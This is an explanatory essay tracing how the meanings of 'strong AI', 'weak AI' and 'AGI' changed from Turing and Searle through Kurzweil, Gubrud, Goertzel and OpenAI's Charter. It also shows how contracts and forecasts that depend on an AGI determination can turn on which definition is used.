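# How Changing Definitions of General Intelligence Have Shaped AI Risk Debate, Contracts, Laws and Forecasts

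## What a definition of general intelligence decides

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that is competent across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the machine must do each task. Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, is competent at one task or a small set of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

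For some years, "AGI" was a term used in technical papers. It now appears in company charters, commercial contracts, government strategies and forecasting questions, and money or legal duties can depend on whether a particular machine counts as AGI. In *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, a 2024 Scientific American explainer, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a policy could apply differently depending on the definition used. Pei Wang of Temple University goes further in the same article, calling a regulation that fits every definition "simply impossible".

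### Mind, breadth and level

People who argue about general intelligence are often arguing about different things: whether a machine has a mind, how many kinds of tasks it can do, or how well it does them.

The oldest question is whether a machine can have a mind. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have one. Most recent definitions of general intelligence leave this question out. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats whether a machine can think as "orthogonal" to what it can do. It also sets consciousness aside for the practical reason that scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. People still raise the question in everyday talk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at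 Google, told the science journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious.

Breadth and level are easier to measure, and a system can have one without the other. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but weak. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, shows how uneven an early one could be. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested the model by giving it a few worked examples of a task and then asking for more of the same. GPT-3 corrected English grammar and used made-up words in plausible sentences after a single definition. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the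 American college entrance exam, it scored 65.2%, against an average of 57% for applicants. Readers who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

GPT-3 was less reliable at arithmetic. It got every two-digit addition right, but only about 80% of three-digit additions, a quarter of four-digit ones and 9–10% of five-digit ones. A cheap calculator makes none of these mistakes, but it can't do any of the other tasks on the list.

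Breadth and performance are only partly independent, though. Morris and colleagues define breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so measuring breadth requires choosing a level first. GPT-3 was very broad if the level is "does noticeably better than guessing", but it loses most of that breadth if the level is "reliable enough to use without checking". High performance on one task is no evidence of breadth, but anyone who calls a system "general" is assuming a level of performance, whether or not they mention it.

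Morris and colleagues make the level explicit by grading systems on a grid with two columns, narrow and general. The rows run from "Emerging", at or slightly above an unskilled human, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, up to "Superhuman", better than everyone. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated superhuman in the narrow column. The leading chatbots of 2023 are "Emerging AGI", and a system that is both general and superhuman is a superintelligence. Calculator software, the standard example of narrow superhuman competence, is in a separate bottom row called "No AI", so its rating depends on an earlier decision about what counts as AI.

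*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, notes Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's objection that the grid's two columns treat breadth as either-or, when a system may master a handful of tasks, many, or nearly all. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides breadth into five grades.

What counts as "human level" can also be disputed, because it depends on which humans a system is compared with. Morris and colleagues include only adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of written English leaves out people who cannot write it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could easily draft contracts better than the median adult in that sample but worse than the median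 lawyer.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a rule under which a stated consequence follows once someone judges that a condition holds. It has four parts: the condition, the judge, the evidence that the judge may admit, and the consequence. Here is an invented example, a sentence in a contract between a company that builds AI models and a customer with an exclusive licence to them:

> The Customer's exclusive licence ends on the day the Developer's board determines, from published test results, that the Developer has built an artificial general intelligence.

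The Customer loses its exclusive licence if the Developer's board decides, based on published test results, that the Developer has built an AGI. Suppose the Developer's best model is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Several groups have said enough about GPT-4 or its contemporaries to show how the board might rule.

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 were already AGIs, because generality was the property that mattered. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people, divides them into ten areas worth 10% each, and reserves the word AGI for a score of 100%. GPT-4 earned 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none for reasoning about novel problems, storing long-term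 memories, or processing images and sound. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI, and its definition includes an economic test.

| Definition the board uses | Has GPT-4 met the condition? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: broad competence is enough | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, at any level with "AGI" in its name | Yes, as "Emerging AGI" |
| Morris and colleagues, at the "Competent" level: the median skilled adult or better on most cognitive tasks | No |
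| Hendrycks and colleagues: the full range of a well-educated adult | No, with a score of 27% |
| OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No; Morris and colleagues match this to their 99th-percentile level, which no general system had reached |

Every row applies the same contract sentence to the same model. The rows differ in what the board should test for, so further tests of GPT-4 would not help it decide. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a broader claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, the claim holds only under the one based on task performance. It fails under three, and under the economic family it can't be settled without evidence that machines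 are replacing workers. One author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the disagreement is clear enough from the definitions themselves.

Replacing the word with a number can still leave room for dispute, because two honest testers can get different numbers from the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then used a set-up that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. At the same effort setting, Astra scored 98.6%, and the best run reached 99.9%. ARC Prize treats both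 figures as legitimate. The lower one comes from conditions that are identical for every company's models, while the higher one comes from conditions that let a model use the features its maker built for it. If the invented contract had said "scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the set-up, Developer and Customer could each have cited a published result in their favour.

ARC Prize also warned that a perfect score on its test would not prove that a system was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said outright that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Its *Results* page has since listed GPT-6.2, a November 2026 model, at 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. Under a contract with the 90% condition, several companies would by now count as having built AGI.

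The parties can also disagree about what evidence is sufficient. Morris and colleagues distinguish a machine that could replace workers from one that has replaced them. Laboratory tests might show that a machine could replace workers, but showing that it has requires deployment, which law, custom or caution may delay for years. A board that insisted on deployment would rule much later than one that accepted test results.

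To assess the judge, Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it. The invented clause does badly on most of these questions. The Developer's board decides, and a yes frees the Developer to sell to the Customer's competitors. A yes could still be correct, but the Customer would have good reason to distrust it. OpenAI and Microsoft faced this problem in their own agreement, and in 2025 they added an independent panel to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI.

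How carefully AGI needs to be defined depends on what follows from the definition. Once OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, could call AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). That vagueness is harmless in a speech, but lawyers would have a hard time with it in a clause that ends a licence.

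### Drift, disagreement and strategic choice

Two parties may mean different things by AGI because someone changed the definition, because the term's meaning shifted without anyone in particular changing it, or because they held incompatible definitions from the start. Their disagreement alone therefore does not prove that someone changed the definition.

Definitional drift happens when the meaning of a term changes but the word, and any rule that contains it, stays the same. The clearest case is physical work. In 1970, computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious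 that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If the Developer and the Customer had signed their contract with the coffee test in mind, a system without a body could satisfy the contract today without any change to its wording.

That change made AGI easier to reach. Agüera y Arcas complains that people merge AGI with superintelligence, which makes AGI harder to reach. The definition can therefore shift in either direction, and a party cannot count on later changes favoring it.

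Definitions of general intelligence differ even at a single point in time. Morris and colleagues examined nine that were all in circulation in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) tabulates a similar range, including the view that general intelligence calls for a scorecard with many dimensions and has no yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones doubts that these differences will fade as evidence accumulates, and borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term like "art" or "democracy" that both describes and praises, so that competent users go on disputing it however much they learn. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether "general intelligence" meets all of Gallie's conditions. The weaker claim, that more evidence won't settle the differences, seems right judging by the table above, where the definitions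 differ over which achievement counts even though GPT-4's scores are not in dispute.

In a strategic choice, a party adopts the definition, or the word, that suits its interests. It may do so when the contract is drafted or wait until a verdict is due. It may also switch to naming a different goal. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's growing preference for naming superintelligence as the goal, and treats such shifts as a debate more about a product's roadmap than about the nature of minds.

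Knowing when a definition was published helps to tell whether it was chosen to suit a conclusion or reflects honest disagreement. The consultancy Forrester published a definition of AGI in August 2025. Thirteen months later, its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that Astra met the lowest of the definition's four stages. Forrester can hardly have shaped the definition to fit Astra, which did not yet exist when the definition was published. But it still had room for choice in judging whether Astra met the criteria, one of which it called "the thin leg", and the announcement ends by offering clients a guidance session.

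OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms of their agreement twice in seven years. Aguilera Briones traces the changes through the public documents and finds the new terms there, but no explanation of why the companies wanted them.

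## How strong AI and weak AI came to mean capability instead of mind

### Turing, Newell and Simon on performance

Thirty years before Searle coined the term "strong AI", the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) pointed out that if "think" means whatever people commonly use it to mean, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he considered absurd. He offered the game instead of a better definition.

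In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he restated the game with a machine playing against a man, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test. Typing hides looks and voices, which Turing considered an advantage because he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by covering it in artificial skin.

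In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questions. He called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he also expected that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

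Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play the game badly, because it thinks so differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but it did not trouble him as long as some machine could play well. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. Examiners question students aloud to find out whether they understand a subject or have learnt it parrot fashion, and Turing thought the game served the same purpose. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering whether machines can think.

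The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon also described intelligence by what a system does. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed that a "physical symbol system" has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols as physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and can create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An ordinary computer with enough memory is close to being one. "Sufficient" meant that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that anything generally intelligent, including a person, must be a physical symbol system.

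Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as a human being's. In any real situation, the system can act in a way that serves its own ends and suits its surroundings, "within some limits of speed and complexity". This closely resembles a modern definition of AGI, since it requires breadth, sets the level at roughly human, and leaves out consciousness. It would work poorly in a contract because nobody could measure "some limits".

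### Searle's two definitions

Searle thought AI researchers were claiming more than good performance. Newell and Simon, for example, had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of human beings. Searle (1980) defined two positions in *Minds, brains, and programs* to separate this claim from more modest ones.

According to weak AI, the main value of the computer in studying the mind is that it "gives us a very powerful tool". For example, it lets psychologists state and test hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and computers with the right programs "can be literally said to understand and have other cognitive states". Strong AI in this sense also includes the claim that the programs explain human cognition, which later definitions dropped.

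Searle used both terms for opinions about computers. Weak AI was a view about what computers are good for, so nobody could build "a weak AI" in his sense. Nor were the two views the lower and upper ends of a scale of ability, because the same program could be a useful tool for psychologists whether or not it had a mind. Searle had no objection to weak AI. In a later article, quoted in MIT course notes, he compared it to using computer models to study the weather, economics or molecular biology. He observed in 1980 that a model of a rainstorm can be very useful, but no one expects it to leave them drenched, and he saw no better reason to expect a model of understanding to understand.

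### The Chinese room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, even though the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored an outline of what usually happens in restaurants. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI believed that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories.

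To test this, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself.

1. He sits locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so to him the characters are meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch. He can follow the rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes.
3. They give him a third batch and more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
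4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the English rules a program.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

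In the room, Searle has the same inputs, outputs and program as the computer. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it. He doesn't, so it isn't enough, and a computer that has nothing more than he has doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle describes the computer's understanding as "zero", rather than partial like his own understanding of German.

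Searle also imagined answering questions about English stories in the same room. Those answers are just as good, but this time he knows what the words mean. He said a program has "a syntax but no semantics", meaning that it has rules for handling symbols by their shape but nothing that gives them meaning. He was more careful about the claim that programs explain human understanding, admitting that he hadn't shown it to be false, only that no one had given a reason to believe it.

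Searle had already tried the example on AI researchers, and he reported their replies along with the universities where he had heard them. People at Berkeley gave him the systems reply. They argued that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also contains the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't.

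Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system is then inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Some defenders then say that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the English one knows that the story is about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if running a program that turns inputs into outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

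Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that the man would share in any understanding that went on inside him, and opponents can reject that assumption. If the memorised rules encoded chess moves as meaningless shapes, the man would be playing good chess without knowing that he was playing chess. Understanding may or may not be able to go on in a person in the same way. Searle accused the systems reply of assuming what it had to prove, and its defenders can say the same of his answer.

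The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, is that Schank's computer doesn't understand its stories because it has no contact with restaurants or hamburgers. On this view, its symbols would mean something if it were inside a robot that had a television camera, arms and legs, and could walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle first noted that anyone who makes this reply gives up a large part of strong AI, by admitting that handling symbols is not enough without causal contact with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know that. He is still matching shapes, so he understands no more than before.

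Others at Berkeley and MIT suggested a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagined the man in the room opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, or junction between nerve cells. The system produces the right answers, but Searle found no understanding in the man or the pipes. He thought the simulation copied the pattern of firings but left out whatever property of real brain tissue produces a mind.

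### Why performance could not establish strong AI

Searle assumed perfect performance in his story, so better answers would not affect his argument. He described one man with two ways of answering questions, both good enough to pass the Turing test, but only one of which involves understanding. Anyone who accepts that description accepts that passing the test does not prove understanding. More tests, longer tests or tests with a robot body would only show more things that the man can do without understanding them.

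Searle accepted behaviour as evidence of a mind when there was no other explanation for it. Some researchers combined the earlier replies and asked about a robot with a simulated brain whose behaviour no one could distinguish from a person's. Searle agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that such a robot had a mind, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. But he thought people should drop the belief if they learned that a formal program accounted for all its behaviour. Strong AI is a claim about what programs can do, so it already includes another explanation for the behaviour.

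Turing's point about other people reappeared as the "other minds" reply to Searle, which held that we judge by behaviour that our neighbours understand things, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what a neighbour has when they understand something, not how anyone knows that they do. He meant the room to show that understanding can't be just a program and its output. Turing had set this question aside as a mystery that could wait, so the two men were to some extent answering different questions.

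Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He expected that an artificial copy of a brain with the same causal powers would have a mind, and he allowed that a different chemistry might also work. But he denied that a program alone could produce a mind. A conscious machine would therefore support strong AI only if its program alone made it conscious.

One of the last replies Searle considered was that engineers will someday build devices with whatever causal powers a mind requires, and that people will call those devices artificial intelligence. He had no objection, except that this "trivializes the project of strong AI", because the name would then cover any artificial means of producing and explaining thought. His opponents' original thesis was precise enough for him to attack, but the redefinition would leave no thesis to test. People later redefined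 strong AI in a way he hadn't discussed, making it something that could be tested by measuring ability.

### From a claim about minds to a level of ability

The widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, turned Searle's terms into two hypotheses. The weak AI hypothesis is that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis is that machines that do so are actually thinking. Russell and Norvig wrote in the 2003 edition, as quoted in Technology Decisions' *The strong and the weak*, that researchers "take the weak AI hypothesis for granted" and have no interest in the strong one.

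Here "strong AI" is still about minds, but it no longer includes the claim that programs explain human psychology. "Weak AI" changed more, from Searle's view about research methods, which hardly anyone would dispute, to a disputed prediction about what machines can do. The course slides *Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety* quote Kenneth Sayre's 1993 judgement that AI research based on "the cult of computationalism" stood "not even a ghost of a chance" of lasting results. Someone who agreed with Sayre could still find computer models useful in psychology, and so accept weak AI in Searle's sense while rejecting it in the textbook's.

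The textbook's definition of weak AI also has no upper limit on capability. A machine that outperformed every human at everything would confirm the weak hypothesis but leave the strong one open.

In a Forbes essay in August 2005, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" to describe a level of ability. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes his definitions in full. Narrow AI is "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", and Kurzweil's examples include programs that route e-mails, diagnose heart disease and land aircraft. Strong AI is "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". *Long Live AI* (Kurzweil Library, 2005), the entry for the essay on Kurzweil's own site, defines strong AI in the same words. Elsewhere in 2005, Kurzweil also used the term for AI that exceeds human intelligence.

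Neither definition mentions understanding or consciousness, and Kurzweil went on to discuss strong AI in terms of the hardware it would need. He estimated that matching all the regions of the brain would take about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times what IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer could then do, and that this much computing power would cost $1,000 by around 2020. The estimate has no bearing on strong AI as Searle defined it, because Searle in his room would not understand Chinese however fast he worked.

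Kurzweil made clear that the new meanings were his own. His essay introduces narrow AI with "what I define as" and follows strong AI with "which I describe as". Other people then used the new meanings without any such notice. For example, 2019 AI course notes from Simon Fraser University define strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do, and weak AI as a system that can do *something* as well as a human or better.

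The second of these definitions completes the change in the meaning of "weak AI". Kurzweil had contrasted "strong" with "narrow", but once "strong" meant broad ability, it was natural to use "weak" for the lack of it. Built In's *Strong AI vs. Weak AI*, an explainer on a technology industry site, calls today's systems "narrow AI, previously called weak AI", and treats strong AI as another name for AGI. This is misleading as history, because Searle used "weak AI" for a way of doing psychology, and Russell and Norvig used it for machines of any breadth. Built In's definition of strong AI also keeps a trace of the older meaning, since it describes AI that can learn, think and adapt "like humans do".

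The newer meaning probably spread partly because "strong" and "weak" ordinarily suggest more and less power, so a reader who has never heard of Searle will guess it. Researchers who didn't care about the strong AI hypothesis also had little reason to defend the term's original meaning, and "AGI" was not yet a familiar alternative. The new definition was openly announced, but it became definitional drift, as described in the previous section, when others repeated it without the announcement.

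### Two machines under the old and new meanings

Suppose engineers build two machines. The first, the performer, passes every behavioural test anyone can devise, in conversation, in paid work and in a robot body, but nobody knows whether it has a mind. The second, the apple sorter, is conscious. It sees red and green as people do, and sometimes it gets bored. Its only skill is sorting apples by colour, which it does as well as a person can.

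| Meaning | The performer | The apple sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's strong AI: the right program is enough for a mind | Leaves the claim undecided | Supports the claim only if its program alone makes it conscious |
| Searle's weak AI: computers are useful tools for studying the mind | Supports the claim if psychologists learn from it | The same |
| Russell and Norvig's weak AI: machines could act as if they were intelligent | Confirms the hypothesis | Gives it little support |
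| Russell and Norvig's strong AI: machines that act intelligently are actually thinking | Leaves the hypothesis undecided | Gives it little support, since it hardly acts intelligently |
| Kurzweil's terms | Is a strong AI | Is a narrow AI |
| Simon Fraser University's terms | Is a strong AI | Is a weak AI |

Searle, like Russell and Norvig, uses "strong AI" and "weak AI" as names for claims, with machines as evidence for or against them. The later definitions make the terms labels for the machines themselves, which anyone can apply by checking what each machine can do. This helps someone who needs a verdict. If the invented licence in the previous section had ended when the Developer built "strong AI" in Kurzweil's sense, the board could at least have tried to rule from published test results. It could not have done so under Searle's definition, because no test result bears on whether a machine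 has a mind.

The labels are also easy to misread. The conscious machine is now the "weak" one, so the label doesn't help someone worried about the treatment of machines that can suffer. A reader who takes Kurzweil's forecast of strong AI by a certain date as a forecast of conscious machines has misunderstood him. The reverse mistake is to cite the Chinese room as a reason to think that machines will never match human ability. Searle's argument sets no limit on performance, since the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Even if he was right about minds, a machine without one could outperform people at everything, and arguments that AI is dangerous do not require it to be conscious.

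### Where the older meaning survives

Philosophers still use "strong AI" for the claim about minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's definition. The encyclopedia's general article, *Artificial Intelligence*, is closer to Russell and Norvig, with weak AI as the claim that machines can act intelligently and strong AI as the further claim that these actions can be real intelligence. Some computer science students learn the same distinction. Tompits (2023), in *Philosophical Foundations of AI*, lecture slides from TU Wien, contrasts machines that act as if they were intelligent with machines that are actually thinking. Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, part of a course on generative models, expects students to explain how narrow and general AI differ from weak and strong AI.

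Elsewhere the two meanings appear side by side. The July 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* warned against confusing the weak AI hypothesis with the distinction between general and narrow AI. The March 2026 version gives "strong AI" as another name for AGI, alongside Newell and Simon's "general intelligent action", and treats weak AI and narrow AI as the same thing. It also notes that some academic sources reserve "strong AI" for programs that experience sentience or consciousness.

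Even specialists combine the two meanings of "strong AI". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a critical study of how people define AGI, includes Searle's "strong AI" in the long discussion of human-level AI. It later cites the same article for a criterion based on consciousness, which definitions of AGI by outcomes leave out. A footnote sketches a possible argument that a definition of AGI should not take a side on whether a machine needs humanlike processes to achieve humanlike results, because that is a question for evidence.

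The plain term "AI" can also suggest the older ambition. The survey *Philosophy of AI* distinguishes a classical tradition, concerned with the mind, from a technical one, concerned with engineering and methods such as machine learning. Because the name suggests the strong claims of the classical tradition, some people have proposed no longer using it for the technical one.

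## How AGI was named and became a company goal

### Gubrud's warning about weapons

When Kurzweil gave "strong AI" its new meaning in 2005, there was already an alternative term, "artificial general intelligence". Its earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warned of a future arms race. Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for technology of building objects molecule by molecule. He worried most about "assemblers", tiny machines that could make weapons and more assemblers. Their number would double with each generation, so a country that started one generation late could face a force twice the size of its own. Each side would therefore want to start before the other, and might also want to attack before the other did.

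Gubrud thought AI could create much the same danger even if nobody built an assembler. During the Cold War, people had limited the pace of weapons development because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. If computers replaced human brains throughout industry and the armed forces, a state could order its whole war machine into action "without delay or resistance". A fully automated production system could also, in principle, build copies of itself.

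This argument depends on machines that can take over the work of human minds, and Gubrud defined AGI accordingly. He meant AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble the brain, be "conscious" or have any other ability that their job didn't require.

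Gubrud wanted nuclear disarmament, a ban on weapons in orbit, monitoring that countries would accept voluntarily, and eventually a single international security system. He used his definition to explain a danger. He did not propose any rule that would take effect when someone built an AGI, so nobody had to apply the definition to a particular machine.

### The book first called "Real AI"

The term spread from a different source. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also ran software companies, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel had given it the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He e-mailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel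 did not love the phrase but soon decided it was better than the other suggestions.

The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together. *The road to AGI* (2022), an episode of DeepMind's own podcast, credits Legg alone. The accounts are compatible if Legg proposed the term and the others agreed to it. Goertzel's account is the most detailed, and he had little reason to credit Legg if the idea was his own.

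Goertzel and Pennachin had considered "strong AI", which Kurzweil was using for roughly the same idea, but they saw two problems with it. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems such as Deep Blue, a rather strong chess player. The term also already had a meaning in philosophy, which Goertzel describes as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. His description is closer to Russell and Norvig's later definition than to Searle's.

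"AGI" had the advantage of suggesting both AI and the "g factor", the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel admitted that the term also had weaknesses, because no real system is completely general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

A few years after choosing the title, Goertzel was told by someone else that Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. The two men worked near each other in Maryland but did not meet until Gubrud came to an AGI conference in 2010. By Goertzel's account, the book's title probably did not come from Gubrud's paper, though Legg or another friend may have seen the phrase somewhere.

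The book came out in hardcover on 30 November 2006 and as an e-book on 17 January 2007, according to Springer's catalogue. Goertzel dates it to 2005, and many later accounts use the 2007 copyright date.

### A research community without one definition

According to the publisher's description of the book, Goertzel and Pennachin "christen" a body of research that had no name. They distinguished it from ordinary AI research because it was "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". AGI was thus the name of both a research programme and the machine that the researchers hoped to build.

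Pei Wang, an AGI researcher who maintains an online introduction to the field, writes that the founders of AI aimed to build thinking machines, but that most of the field turned to specific problems in the 1970s and 1980s. He explains that many AGI researchers saw AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from the specialised work that had taken over the name. About 40 researchers attended an AGI workshop in 2006. The community began holding its own conferences in 2008 and started a journal in 2009.

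Its members agreed that they should study intelligence as a whole, but not on what would count as success. Wang lists several meanings of "general" that are still in use. A general system may be one that can solve every problem humans can solve, or every problem a computer can solve in principle. Wang's own system, NARS, is meant to be general in another sense, that it can *try* any problem someone can represent to it. Critics have also attacked AGI as the idea of a machine that can solve all problems, but Wang says no AGI researcher has proposed this. In 2007 he and Goertzel wrote that they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

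On that view, a system could be an AGI before it was good at anything, as long as it could learn. This definition makes sense for researchers who want to know whether they have found the right design, but it would be of little use to a customer who wanted work done.

### From DeepMind's ambition to OpenAI's Charter

Legg later co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010. According to a BBC article reposted as *Do We REALLY Have a Long Way to Go* (2020), DeepMind often spoke of AGI in its early years and promised machines as smart as humans in every area. Google bought the company for about £400 million in 2014. The mission statement on DeepMind's website at the time was "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". It did not include the term AGI or any way to tell when the company had achieved its goal.

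OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its launch announcement, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, used the phrase "human-level AI". In April 2018 OpenAI adopted a Charter that made its central mission ensuring that all of humanity benefits from AGI. The Charter uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company would try to build AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve the same outcome. In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project under certain conditions.

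Some readers still understood AGI as a claim about the kind of mind a machine has. The day after the Charter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported that OpenAI wanted machines "with real intelligence". That phrase is close to the title Goertzel had rejected, and the Charter's definition includes nothing about whether a machine's intelligence is real.

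### What the three definitions count

The Forbes history *Artificial general intelligence or AGI* (2024) quotes Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of AGI, which covers systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in different contexts. They also expected such systems to learn to solve unfamiliar problems.

| | Gubrud | Goertzel and Pennachin | OpenAI's Charter |
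|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Nearly all industrial and military work that needs a human mind | A variety of complex problems and contexts | Most economically valuable work |
| Level | Equals or exceeds the brain in complexity and speed, and can replace a person | No fixed level | Better than humans |
| Qualities of the system | General knowledge and reasoning | Self-understanding, self-control and learning | High autonomy |
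| Left out | Consciousness, and any ability the job doesn't need | Economic and military usefulness | Understanding, consciousness and the ability to learn |

Gubrud and OpenAI both define AGI by the human work it could do, while Goertzel and Pennachin define it by the system's own abilities. Their definition might include a machine that could learn any trade but had not yet learnt one, which would fail the test in OpenAI's Charter. It would exclude a machine that did most jobs superbly but had no understanding of itself, even though that machine would pass the Charter's test.

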